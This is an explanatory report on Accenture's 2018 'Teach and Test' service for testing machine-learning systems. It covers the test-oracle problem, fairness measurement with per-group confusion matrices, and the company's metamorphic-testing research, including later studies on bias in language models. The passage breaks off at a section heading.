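# Accenture's 2018 "Teach and Test" Method for Testing AI Systems

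## What did Accenture launch in February 2018, and why did it call it testing?

Teach and Test is a method for preparing and checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, launched it on 20 February 2018 as the core of a commercial testing service. The customers were companies that had begun to use machine learning in their own business, such as in a chatbot on a financial company's website. In the Teach stage, a team checks the data from which a system will learn and compares candidate models to choose one. In the Test stage, the team checks the chosen model's outputs on test data before release and in live use afterwards. Accenture also used the name for the software that supports this work.

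Companies had paid for software testing long before they bought AI, and Accenture sold the new service as more of the same kind of work. But the usual way of testing software suits machine learning poorly.

### Testing with and without an answer key

Suppose a shop's program has to add 20% tax to a price. A tester enters 50 and expects 60. If the program returns 61, it has a bug. The input and the expected output together make a test case. The test oracle is whatever tells the tester the correct output, which here is the written requirement plus some arithmetic. Almost all standard testing techniques rely on such pairs of inputs and expected outputs, according to *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Accenture's research laboratory in Bangalore.

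In supervised machine learning, a training algorithm uses labelled examples to produce a model that turns inputs into outputs, so nobody writes the rule by hand. One of the programs in the Bangalore paper reads handwritten digits. Each image is an 8-by-8 grid of pixels, stored as 64 numbers for shades of grey, and has a label from 0 to 9. The algorithm uses the labelled images (the training data) to set the model's internal numbers so that the model can tell the ten digits apart. The developers then run the model on labelled images kept out of training (the test data) and count the correct answers. If it gets 190 out of 200 right, its accuracy is 95%. They need separate images because a model can fit its training images perfectly and still fail on somebody else's handwriting.

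That 95% is a measurement, but a tester usually wants to know whether the program does what it should. Dwarakanath and colleagues give three reasons why an independent testing team that receives a learned model just before release mostly cannot determine this from input and output pairs.

An image classifier accepts any image, so its possible inputs are too many to list. Even if each pixel in the digit program could take only 16 shades, there would be 16 to the power of 64 possible images, a number with 78 digits.

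The right answer may also be unknown or too expensive to obtain. Nobody knows next week's weather, for example, whereas a person can label a digit at a glance. Researchers called programs with this problem "non-testable" well before the current wave of AI. Image classifiers pose a subtler version of the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier puts an image in an obviously wrong class with a score of 0.882. A correctly written program might produce the same class from that training data, and nobody can tell by looking whether the score should have been 0.882 or 0.7.

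Finally, one wrong answer does not prove there is a bug. A model with 95% accuracy will make about ten mistakes in 200, and its developers know this when they release it. Dwarakanath and colleagues list four possible causes of a mistake: poor training data, a badly chosen model design, a training run that arrived at the wrong function, or an error in the code. They write that in practice people almost always blame the data and ask the developers to collect more, which does not help if the code is at fault.

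The tester is left to gather many real inputs and have people judge the outputs one at a time. The researchers call this the human oracle, and they expected it to be very expensive. A company that already employed many testers could reasonably see a market for this work.

### The launch

In April 2017, Accenture launched its Touchless Testing Platform, which automates the testing of ordinary business software and draws on a library of more than 76,000 reusable test scenarios, scripts and conditions from 33 industries (Accenture, 2017). Accenture's *Putting AI to Test* (2017), a set of slides from the same year, separates the question of whether testers can use AI from the question of how to test AI. The slides offer several products for the first, but for the second they mostly list things to check in a virtual agent, from its coverage of business processes to its security, tone and fairness.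 They illustrate the problem with an airline chatbot that starts giving directions to the emergency door when a traveller asks how to crash the flight.

Accenture began selling Teach and Test in February 2018, ten months after the Touchless platform. In its press release, Accenture (2018) promised that the method "ensures that AI systems are producing the right decisions", though no test can ensure that. The release quoted two executives who had also spoken for the Touchless platform. Bhaskar Ghosh, group chief executive of Accenture Technology Services, argued that companies needed better ways to train and maintain AI systems to avoid harm to "business performance, brand reputation, compliance and humans". Kishore Durg, who led the global testing business and also held a post in growth and strategy, argued that AI needs a different kind of testing. That September, Durg and Escrig (2018)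 presented the method in *Teach and test your AI systems*, during an Accenture-sponsored session at an AI conference in San Francisco. Durg's biography there listed acquisitions and new ventures alongside the testing group.

In the release, Accenture described AI testing as one part of "a complete range of testing services" for "quality engineering professionals". Quality engineering is Accenture's other name for quality assurance, the work of checking that software meets its requirements. Accenture also mentioned more than 1,000 testing clients in more than 40 industries, but those figures cover its whole testing business. It did not say how many clients had bought the AI service, though it described two pieces of work, one on a virtual agent and one on a tool for reading customer sentiment.

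Accenture continued to classify the service as testing. In July, it bought a tool for analysing software tests from a small Californian firm. Accenture (2018) described the purchase as its latest investment in AI testing, mentioned the Teach and Test launch in the next sentence, and said it had more than 250 patents and patent applications related to software testing.

Outside coverage added little, so almost everything the public knows about the launch comes from Accenture. *Accenture Technology launches AI testing services* (2018), a report on the trade site Consultancy.uk, connected the launch with new regulation, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its large potential fines. This link is plausible, but Accenture had spoken only of compliance in general. Tech Monitor opened with a joke about technology hype, then relayed Accenture's account without checking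 it.

### What the word "testing" implied

Accenture never explained why it called the service testing rather than, say, AI ethics, so the reasons have to be inferred. The simplest is that the buyer already existed. A large company has a department that tests software, with a budget, a place in the release schedule and quite possibly a contract with Accenture. That department would also benefit from working on a more prominent subject. In about 2016, HFS Research's *Accenture Pushes Envelope on Testing Services with Artificial Intelligence* observed that testing remained "a secondary concern" for many organisations when they set their technology goals. At the client event the analysts attended, some of the audience had begun to automate their tests, but nobody had tried the AI tools Accenture was recommending.

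Accenture also appealed to companies' fear of public failure. *Putting the promises of artificial intelligence to the test*, an opinion piece in Employee Benefit News written from Accenture's perspective, lists self-driving cars that cause accidents and bots that pick up gender and racial bias, and attributes these failures to too little training or testing. On that view, a biased chatbot is a defective product, which companies have procedures for handling.

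As a result, ethics and compliance became items on a checklist to go through before release and again afterwards. In its announcement, Accenture mentioned "gender, ethnic and other biases" in the same sentence as choosing the best-performing model, and put explanations next to performance targets. The advantage of this approach is that a named team has to do the check at a fixed point in the schedule, and a failed check can hold up a release, which a statement of principles cannot do. The idea has also lasted. The International Actuarial Association's (2025) guidance on testing AI models lists fairness, explainability and accountability among the core principles around which testers should define their objectives.

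But a checklist item needs a requirement behind it, and "unbiased" is not a requirement until somebody chooses a measure. Accenture acknowledged in a later submission on AI standards to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that "there is no one definition of fairness". This is the oracle problem again. Unlike the tester of the tax program, who can look up the rate, the tester of a recruitment model has no reference for what a fair shortlist would be. Someone with the authority to decide has to settle that first. A testing department usually lacks that authority, and it usually isn't in a position to ask whether the company should build the system at all.

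The label "testing" was also a little narrow for a product that included choosing data and models. That is development work, and an independent testing team normally sees an application only after the developers have finished it. Bringing testers in earlier is sensible when so many faults begin in the data, but it makes them somewhat less independent. In both client cases in the release, Accenture used the method to train the system as well as to check it, so the firm was partly checking its own work.

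### How different is AI testing?

Durg argued that traditional application testing is "deterministic, with a finite number of scenarios that can be ...", whereas AI systems need "a limitless approach to testing". In *Teach and Test*, an undated product page, Accenture made a stronger claim about traditional testing, saying that once an ordinary system has passed all its test cases, "it is guaranteed to work as expected in production".

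Passing tests does not prove that a program has no bugs. A program that adds two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can receive 2 to the power of 64 different pairs, about 18 billion billion. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need roughly 585 years to get through them. A real tester tries a few dozen. The program can pass all of those tests and still fail on a pair that nobody tried, perhaps one whose sum is too large to store. Passing shows that the program works on the tested cases and gives some reason for confidence about the others. Testers stop writing scenarios at some point, and the program in live use will meet inputs that are not on their list.

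Software can pass its test cases and still have hidden faults in production. For example, when Accenture announced its Touchless platform in 2017, it described helping a trading company diagnose "critical and hidden faults" in its custom software.

The product page contrasts "deterministic" testing with the "probabilistic" output of AI, which conflates two different things. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A trained model can be deterministic and still report its answers as probabilities, and it can be consistently wrong. When Dwarakanath and colleagues trained an image classifier several times, the results varied from run to run, which they traced to the random numbers the program used. Fixing the starting point of those random numbers removed the variation on an ordinary processor, but it persisted on a graphics processor, and they could not find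 out why. Randomness is therefore a practical nuisance in testing AI, but the job would be hard even without it.

Testing can't literally be "limitless" either, because no client pays for unlimited tests, and Teach and Test itself used finite sets of test data. Accenture put it better in the NIST submission, writing that nobody can test every combination of inputs to an AI model, though this is equally true of the program that adds two numbers. Perhaps Durg meant that checking should continue after release, since the Test stage continues in live use. That is good advice, but companies monitor their ordinary software too.

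A tester can still conclude less from a passed test of a learned model than from a passed test of the adding program. The adding program's requirement covers every pair of numbers, including those nobody tried. The tester can also read the code, see that it handles all small positive numbers in the same way, and use one pair to check millions. A learned model's requirement is often only a collection of labelled examples, and the model may treat similar inputs differently. In the same submission, Accenture describes attacks that reword a text without changing its meaning and still cause language software to misclassify it. A correct answer on one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the next one right, even when a human reader would take the two to mean the same.

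## What happened in the two stages, and what results did Accenture report?

Accenture describes each Teach and Test tool in a line or two on its product page. Most of the techniques it names are standard, and its developers combined them in Java, R and Python. A reader can therefore work out roughly how a team would have used them, but it is harder to tell how well they worked.

### Preparing the data

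The Teach stage began with the training data. Some of it was structured, meaning it was stored in tables whose columns had known meanings. In a table of past loan applications, a quality check would look for missing incomes, duplicate applicants or an age of 212. Social bias is harder to find, because every entry can be correct while the table contains very few women, or records the decisions of loan officers who treated women worse. A tester can count the women but has no set of correct decisions to compare with the recorded ones.

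Unstructured data, such as free text and images, has no column for gender or race, though a résumé may reveal either through the name of a school or a sports club. Accenture promised to detect and remove gender and race bias in unstructured data too, but did not explain how.

The labels can also be wrong. In its *AI RFI Response* (2018), a letter to the US government about research priorities, Accenture put the error rate of human labelling at up to 35–40%, citing a 2015 paper on an image-recognition contest. It argued that better labelling could improve accuracy more than better algorithms. Bad labels harm both training and testing, since a model learns from them and a tester who relies on them will mark some correct answers as mistakes.

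If the data were unsuitable, the framework could generate "neutral data (synthetic data)". Accenture did not define "neutral". One common method is to copy a sentence and swap the gendered words, so that the data include both "she managed a team of ten" and "he managed a team of ten", and the pronoun no longer helps predict who got the job. Another is to create extra records for a group that has too few. Either can help, but a program trained on biased records to generate new ones will tend to reproduce the bias.

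The framework also had a paraphrase generator for virtual agents. A virtual agent usually sorts each message into an intent, such as "block my card", and customers express the same intent in many ways. Writing enough examples by hand takes a lot of work when an agent has hundreds of intents, according to *Quick Starting Dialog Systems with Paraphrase Generation* (2022). Developers often start from a page of frequently asked questions, which rarely has several examples of each intent. Accenture's generator used dictionaries. A program can quickly build 60 sentences from five openings, three verbs and four nouns that mean roughly the same. A person would still have to check them, because some will be nonsense, such as a sentence that replaces a "charge" on an account with an "accusation".

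Accenture said that the generator sped up the creation of test data and that the framework trained virtual agents on generated data. If one dictionary supplied both the training and test data, the test would repeat patterns the agent had already seen, and the agent would score too high. *Artificial intelligence based virtual agent trainer* (Rajagopal, Manickam and colleagues, 2020), an Accenture patent with no stated link to Teach and Test, describes a system with this weakness. It generates training phrases, builds conversations from those same phrases, runs them on the agent and checks the intents and replies. This would catch a broken conversation flow, but it would be a weaker test of how the agent copes with real customers, who don't write like the generator.

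### Choosing a model

Once the data was ready, the team compared its candidate models statistically. This matters because test sets are often small. Suppose one digit reader gets 190 of 200 images right and another gets 192. The second leads by one percentage point, but the standard error of each score (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 1.5 points, so a different 200 images could easily put the first one ahead.

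A team that tries twenty models and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to overrate it, since that score was probably partly luck. The usual remedy is to hold back another batch of examples for a final measurement. In its press release, Accenture did not name a statistical test, say how many models a team would try, or say what the team should do when the most accurate model is also the least fair.

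### Counting the mistakes

In the Test stage, the team compared the chosen model's outputs with key performance indicators, the targets a business sets. For a virtual agent, these might include the share of questions it answers without human help. For models that sort cases into classes, Accenture used a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect answers by type. The table separates mistakes that a single accuracy figure combines, such as rejecting a good applicant and accepting a bad one.

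In an invented example, a company uses a model to screen 1,000 job applicants from two groups and knows who is qualified. Group A has 400 qualified and 400 unqualified applicants. Group B has 100 of each.

| Invented example | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 90% |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 65% |
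| Everyone | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 85% |

Overall accuracy is 85%, which might well meet the company's target, but the model rejects 10% of the qualified people in group A and 60% of those in group B. The matrix for everyone shows only the combined rate, 20%. The error rate for unqualified people would not reveal the difference either, because the model wrongly accepts 10% of them in both groups.

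Group B is small, so the model's mistakes on it have little effect on overall accuracy. If the model rejected every qualified person in group B, overall accuracy would fall only to 81%.

The remedy is to make a separate confusion matrix for each group, which requires knowing which group each person belongs to. According to its *Hiring Process AI FAQ*, Accenture uses applicants' legal gender and ethnicity to check that its recruitment training data represent them and to evaluate the screening model regularly for accuracy and bias. It says the data are pseudonymised and anonymised and never used person by person. On the Teach and Test page, Accenture describes confusion matrices only as a way to validate accuracy and does not mention separate ones for each group.

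### Two meanings of "bias"

The page's "Bias Detection" feature consists of learning curves, which chart a model's score against the number of examples it learned from. The team might train a model on 100 examples, then 500, then 2,000, each time measuring its score on those examples and on others it has not seen. *Validation curves*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends the chart for estimating how much adding training data would help and whether a model's error comes more from bias or from variance.

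Bias here means statistical bias, the error of a model too simple for the pattern in the data. A straight line cannot follow electricity demand that rises in the morning and falls at night, however many days of data it gets. It scores poorly on both training and new examples, so the two curves settle close together at a low level. Variance is error from depending too much on the particular training examples. A model with high variance does very well on those examples and much worse on new ones. This leaves a wide gap between the curves, which more data often narrows. Rudzicz's university course notes, *M14*, introduce the problem as a model that "gets worse when it gets 'better'", meaning that a richer model makes fewer errors on its training data and more on new data.

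For a model that predicts a number, the average squared error on new cases can be split into parts:

expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

Training the same kind of model many times on different samples produces different predictions. Statistical bias is the distance between the true value and the average prediction, variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. If true demand is 100 units and the predictions average 90 with a standard deviation of 5, the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 25.

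That formula doesn't refer to groups of people, and an ordinary learning curve plots one score for everybody. The invented hiring model might score 86% on its training data and 85% on new applicants, and a tester would see two curves close together at a respectable level. Separate curves for groups A and B would show the difference, but only because the results were split by group, and two confusion matrices would show it with less effort.

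Splitting the curves would not help if the labels are unfair. Suppose "qualified" really means that a manager hired the person in the past, and managers often turned away good people from group B. A model that copied the managers perfectly would get perfect scores and have no measurable statistical bias. Reducing statistical bias can increase social bias, because a more flexible model may reproduce a prejudice in the data that a simpler one missed. A model that rejects everybody fits the data poorly but treats both groups the same.

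Accenture used the word "bias" for both statistical error and discrimination. On the same short page, it promised to remove gender and race bias from data, offered learning curves to detect "bias and variance", and listed less negative publicity from biased decisions as a benefit. Its summary of the Test stage lists the statistical terms "bias, variance, and accuracy", which a buyer could easily think meant a check for discrimination. Accenture said that another technique, metamorphic testing, finds "bias / accuracy issues" in models for images and language, but did not say which kind of bias. It put a more direct check in a separate product, the AI Fairness Tool, which Insurance Journal (2018) reported in June of that year. According to CRN's *Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool'*, the user selects sensitive variables and sees how they relate to the model's other inputs.

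### Explanations and live use

In the Test stage, the team was also supposed to assess whether a system could explain how it had reached a decision. Accenture published very little about how to do this. Its product page offers a data scientist's "translation of model findings into understandable decisions" for business owners, which sounds as if a person writes the explanations and no one tests them. In its Employee Benefit News piece, Accenture promises "an explanation of the outcome based on logic" but gives no details. The published description of Durg and Escrig's conference session contains no procedure either, though it cites a survey in which 72% of executives said their organisations sought customers' trust by being transparent about AI decisions.

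A real test would need to check at least whether the person affected can understand the explanation and whether it matches what the model did. Suppose an applicant is told that a system rejected her for lack of experience. A tester could add five years of experience to her résumé and run the system again. If her score doesn't change, the explanation is probably false, however clear it sounds. Accenture's teams may have done something like this for clients, but in its public descriptions the company doesn't give a pass mark or say who would judge.

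After release, the team was to keep monitoring the system with cloud-based tools. A virtual agent that worked at first may fail later, when the company launches a new product and customers start asking about it. Accenture did not say what the tools measured, how often, or what result would make a client withdraw a model. Its one example of the Test stage's "innovative techniques" was a patent-pending way to test object recognition faster, which has little obvious connection to monitoring.

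A team monitoring a live system also lacks much of the information that a tester has before release. The hiring company learns how the people it accepted perform, but seldom finds out how those it rejected would have performed, so it can't fill in the "qualified, rejected" column, where the unfairness in the invented example appears. The team can still watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the share of accepted people from each group.

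### The client cases

Accenture reported three uses of the method without naming the clients. The best known is the financial company's virtual agent. Accenture said the agent was trained "80 percent faster than previously possible" and reached 85% accuracy on customer recommendations. Accenture had also wanted the agent to hold unbiased conversations and pass customers to a human when necessary, but it gave no figure for either.

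The speed claim has no baseline. "Previously possible" could refer to the client's last project, an Accenture estimate or the usual time in the industry. Training might mean the computer's running time or the weeks people spent writing example sentences. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to less time or higher speed. If the work used to take ten weeks, 80% less time means two weeks, while 1.8 times the old speed means about five and a half. Accenture probably meant less time, since it used "cut in half" and "50 percent acceleration" for the same result in the sentiment case below.

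The 85% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations Accenture checked, who decided which were right, and how many customers needed each product. If 85% of customers needed the same account, an agent that always recommended it would also be right 85% of the time. Nothing suggests that this agent treated customers as unequally as the invented hiring model treats applicants, but the accuracy figure cannot rule it out, and Accenture gave no error rates by group.

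Digital Journal's *Accenture’s new AI testing tools can accelerate training by 80%* reported "an 85 percent improvement in accuracy", which made the result sound more impressive than the 85% accuracy Accenture reported. If an 85% improvement had brought the agent to 85% accuracy, it would have started at about 46%, but Accenture never published a starting figure.

The sentiment tool analysed social media, news and other sources to assess how people felt about a brand's service. Accenture said it had halved the training time. It also said the right training data enabled the tool to identify sentiment correctly in different contexts, but it published no accuracy figure. In the Employee Benefit News piece, it called the data "unbiased" because they had the right balance of sentiments for the subject. Correcting an imbalance is useful because, if nine posts in ten are favourable, a model that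 labels every post favourable is 90% accurate but misses every complaint. However, balancing praise and complaints does not show that the tool interprets posts by different groups of people equally well.

Accenture had some good reasons to say so little. Client work is often confidential, and a financial firm may not want the public to know that its website gives 15 wrong recommendations in every 100. Faster training also has commercial value even if accuracy stays the same, because the client pays for less labour and can retrain the model sooner when customers start using new words. Still, Accenture could probably have published the old training time and the number of test conversations without identifying anyone.

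In the recruitment case, the client wanted AI to shortlist applicants, and certain words were skewing the results. Accenture's team calculated a bias score for each job description and résumé, showed how bias influenced recruiting decisions, and rewrote or adjusted the job descriptions so that the AI could learn from unbiased text. Accenture claimed more accurate screening and better diversity but gave no figures for this case. It also did not explain the score's scale or formula, or say what score was too high.

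Accenture used a more definite measure for a résumé-matching system that it built for its own hiring in about 2019, which Cooper described in *Responsible AI in Practice*. The team agreed with its stakeholders that the share of women among proposed candidates must stay within five percentage points of their share among applicants. If 60% of applicants for a job were women, women should make up between 55% and 65% of the candidates proposed. Cooper reported that the two shares were almost identical overall after the correction, though recruiters had not yet piloted the system.

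The same rule would flag the invented hiring model, because group B makes up 20% of its applicants and only 11% of those it accepts, a gap of nine points. But a model can satisfy the rule and still be unfair. If this one accepted 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group B, that group would make up exactly 20% of the accepted applicants, yet the model would still reject half of group B's qualified applicants, compared with 10% of group A's.

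To reach its target, Cooper's team used a program that represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The program then measured how far each word leaned towards "man" or "woman" and gave less weight to those that leaned too far. *Tunable Bias Reduction Pipeline* (McGovern, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), an Accenture patent that lists Cooper as an inventor, describes a version in which the user sets a target ratio of male-leaning to female-leaning words. If the system can't reach that ratio without harming the model's performance, it offers the next-best one, which the user can accept or reject. The user can therefore see the compromise, but a balanced vocabulary doesn't guarantee a balanced shortlist. Neither Cooper nor the patent connects this work with Teach and Test, so we can't use it to determine how the client's bias score worked.

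Cleaning the text may not be enough. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) studied how recruitment models learn demographic bias from their data and proposed a way to reduce the gender information that reaches them. *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project Based Recruitment*, a student project, found that gender was recoverable even from anonymised résumés. And if the client's system learned from past hiring decisions, rewriting the job descriptions would not change those decisions. Accenture could have checked the effect by comparing the shortlists from before and after the change and counting the qualified people from each group who were left out, but it published no such comparison for this client.

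## How did Accenture's technique for finding bugs in AI programs work?

The "patent-pending normalization technique" for object recognition that Accenture mentioned at the launch was very probably a form of metamorphic testing. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes a program's input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Accenture did not explain its technique or identify the patent.

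The dates fit, since Accenture filed a provisional patent application in India on 9 October 2017, four months before the launch. The US patent that followed, *Verification by metamorphic testing of applications that utilize artificial intelligence* (Dwarakanath, Podder and colleagues, 2019), lists normalization among six kinds of check. Kishore Durg, the testing executive quoted in the release, is one of the patent's eight inventors. The other seven wrote the 2018 Bangalore paper on image classifiers, where they prove that the normalization check is sound and note that it runs very quickly.

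This inference is well supported but not proven. Accenture had many other patents and applications related to software testing, and normalization is a routine step in machine learning. The US application dates from September 2018, so its wording does not show that the earlier Indian filing covered normalization. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if Accenture had another pending patent on a normalization technique for testing object recognition.

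### Comparing two outputs

The computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs without a test oracle (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

A tester who doesn't know the tax rate in the earlier shop program can still enter prices of 50 and 100 and check that the second total is twice the first. If the program returns 61 and 121, it has a bug, perhaps a stray 1 added to every total. But if the programmer typed 22% instead of 20%, the program returns 61 and 122 and passes the check.

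The rule that doubling the price doubles the total is a metamorphic relation. A tester can apply it to any price, so one rule gives her as many tests as she wants.

### Why normalizing twice changes nothing

Dwarakanath and colleagues tested a ResNet, a type of neural network with many layers, that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Before classifying a photograph, the program normalizes it by subtracting the mean of its pixel values from each value and dividing by their standard deviation:

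x' = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Take an image with just three pixel values, 10, 20 and 30. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is about 8.16, so the normalized values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. These new values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing them again means subtracting 0 and dividing by 1, which changes nothing:

x'' = (x' − 0) / 1 = x'

A tester can therefore run the program on the original photograph and then on a copy that she has already normalized. The network should receive −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both times, so the program must produce the same output. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code. For example, if a programmer had left out the normalization step, the network would receive 10, 20 and 30 from the original and −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from the copy.

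The tester can use this method without knowing what the photograph shows, but she needs to know how the program works. The proof applies because this program normalizes each image separately. If a program instead used the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set, normalizing an image beforehand would change what the network received, and the proof would fail.

### The other relations

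The researchers used three more relations for the ResNet and four for the handwritten-digit reader. The digit reader is a support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns boundaries between classes and scores each image by its distance from a boundary. The researchers tested a linear version, which has straight boundaries, and a nonlinear one.

| Change | Program | Retraining needed? | Expected result |
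|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize the test images | ResNet | No | Same output |
| Multiply the test images by a constant | ResNet | No | Same output |
| Reorder the colour channels | ResNet | Yes | Very similar output |
| Rotate or mirror the images | ResNet | Yes | Very similar output |
| Reorder the pixels | Both SVMs | Yes | Same output |
| Reorder the training examples | Both SVMs | Yes | Same output |
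| Add a constant to every pixel | Nonlinear SVM | Yes | Same output |
| Multiply a test image by 2 and by 3 | Linear SVM | No | Score changes in two equal steps |

Scaling works on the ResNet for the same reason normalization does. Doubling 10, 20 and 30 also doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the normalized values are still −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The nonlinear SVM depends on differences between the pixels of two images, and adding the same constant to both doesn't change those differences.

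The colour and rotation relations are less exact. If every training and test image has its red and blue channels swapped, a network with its weights swapped to match will give the same answers as before. But training starts from random weights and may not find those weights. The researchers therefore trained ResNet on four image collections, and three other network designs on one of them, and found that the results varied little.

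A tester who receives a finished model from another company may be unable to retrain it. In the patent, Dwarakanath and colleagues describe software that chooses relations based on the type of model and whether the tester has its source code and training data.

### Planting bugs

The researchers used mutation testing to check how well the relations worked. They planted artificial bugs in the programs, one at a time, and counted how many the relations exposed. This step was optional in the patent application, *Verification of Applications That Utilize Artificial Intelligence* (Dwarakanath, Podder and colleagues, 2019), but every claim in the granted patent includes it.

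A software tool generated 459 faulty versions of the ResNet program. The researchers discarded those that crashed, those whose output did not change, and those that only altered settings such as the learning rate, which left 16. In one, a plus sign in the formula that guides training had become a minus sign, which pushed the network to fit its training examples too closely. The same process left six bugs in each version of the digit reader.

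Dwarakanath and colleagues caught all 12 of the digit-reader bugs and 8 of the 16 ResNet bugs. The total is 20 out of 28, or 71%, which is the figure in their abstract. However, the 12 digit-reader bugs were the same six bugs in both versions of the program. Counting them once gives 14 out of 22, or 64%. All six also made the same kind of mistake, reading an image's label from the wrong column of the data file. Reordering the pixels exposed them because it put a different number in that column. The ResNet result of 50% is therefore a better measure of how well the method catches a variety of bugs.

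Normalization caught one of the 16 ResNet bugs, but scaling caught the same one, so the total would still have been eight without normalization. Together, the two relations that need no retraining caught two bugs. Finding the other six required retraining, and one training run on the full CIFAR-10 set, a standard collection of photographs, took about 105 hours. Running all the colour and rotation variants takes 13 training runs, or about 57 days one after another on the same processor. The technique Accenture advertised was fast but found few bugs in this experiment.

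The researchers cut the training time to about ten hours by using only 10% of CIFAR-10, which gave them 5,029 training images and 1,010 test images. They expected similar results on the full data but did not test this. The experiments still took 163 days of computing. The researchers ran them all on ordinary processors because they could not remove the random variation on graphics processors, which companies commonly use to train networks.

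They also had to choose a limit for the colour and rotation tests, and reported a bug when the spread in the network's loss, a measure of its error, went above 9. The spread never went above 4.8 in correct programs, and any limit from 5 to 9 would have given the same count. But it reached only 9.1 for two of the planted bugs, so a limit of 10 would have reduced the ResNet total to six.

None of the relations caught any of the four bugs in the network's architecture. One of these bugs gave the network more adjustable weights than its designers intended. A network with the wrong structure can respond to rotated or recoloured images as consistently as one with the right structure, so it can pass the tests.

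### Correct code and fair decisions

Dwarakanath and colleagues described their work as verification rather than validation. Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, which here means whether the code correctly carries out the chosen learning method on the given data. Validation checks whether the program works well in practice. For example, a tester who mirrors a photograph of a bird and expects the classifier to recognise it is doing validation. In the researchers' version, the network trains on mirrored images too, and the test only requires the answer to stay the same, even if it is wrong.

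A program can therefore pass every relation in the table and still discriminate. The invented hiring model from the previous section rejects 60% of the qualified people in group B. If a tester reorders the columns of applicant data and retrains the model, a correctly written program will still reject the same people, because it is processing the data it received as it should.

Accenture's product page listed bias detection under metamorphic testing, although the relations its researchers published can't detect discrimination. Other relations can. For example, a tester could change only the name on a résumé, from Emily to Lakisha, and check that the score stays the same. She would not need to know whether the applicant was qualified, so she could even run the test on a live system. Accenture may have used relations like this, but it did not say so.

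This kind of relation needs a different justification from the normalization relation, which follows from the program's arithmetic. Somebody has to choose the rule about names as a requirement, and most people would accept it. It is harder to say what should happen if the tester removes a year of parental leave, because an employer might argue that the year of experience matters. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relations that add, remove or substitute sensitive attributes. The researchers refined some of these relations based on how well they detected unfairness in pilot experiments. That is a sensible way to find useful tests, but it doesn't show that a fair model would pass them.

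Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave 14 large language models (LLMs) 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap.

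A small average gap can hide many broken relations, though. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. These opposing differences partly cancel out in the average. Each of the later models, including the four with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may come from sensitivity to any change of name, which a tester could check by swapping two names from the same group.

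The tester also has to decide which output to compare. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) changed one signal at a time, such as age or disability, in artificial résumés based on 100 candidates. The changes in scores and shortlists stayed within their limits, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking was borderline. A recruiter who reads from the top of the list might care about that movement even if the shortlist contains the same people.

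### Metamorphic testing in 2025 and 2026

In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, Rehman and Izurieta (2025) addressed the problem of random variation. They objected that removing the randomness is not always possible and can slow training or prevent some software from running. Instead, for each relation, they trained a network 30 times on the original images and 30 times on altered ones, then compared the results with statistical tests. They tried this on two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using alterations such as blurring and rotation, and caught six of the seven planted bugs in each.

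Their 86% is not directly comparable with Accenture's 71%, because the programs, bugs and relations were different. Repeated training also takes a lot of computation, and at the 5% significance level they used, about one comparison in twenty will raise a false alarm even if the code is correct. The bug they missed made every trained network give the same answer for every image, so no alteration could change the output and the program satisfied every relation.

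Most recent work concerns language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies. Chen, one of the inventors of metamorphic testing, is a co-author. Of the 93 studies, 70 used metamorphic testing on language models or systems built from them, and 34 used language models to help create the tests, with some doing both. In one of the paper's examples, a program that judges sentiment should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label.

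Relations about language are less reliable than the normalization proof, since a small change in wording can change the right answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Terragni and two colleagues ran 561,297 tests on three models, including GPT-4, using 36 relations. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average, but when the team checked 937 of these failures by hand, only about 62% were real. If that share held throughout, roughly 11% of the tests exposed a real fault. All three models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

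Zheng and colleagues warn that an overly strict relation raises false alarms and an overly loose one misses failures. They also recommend repeating each test, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Terragni advises companies to start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes. If the share of false alarms stays about the same, a sudden rise in failures suggests the change has made the system worse.

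## How did Teach and Test fit into Accenture's responsible AI work, and what became of it?

While Accenture's testing business sold Teach and Test, a separate team at the firm was developing advice and tools on fairness, transparency and accountability, which Accenture called responsible AI. Both groups offered to find bias in clients' models, and Accenture described their work in much the same language.

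### Raising AI like a child

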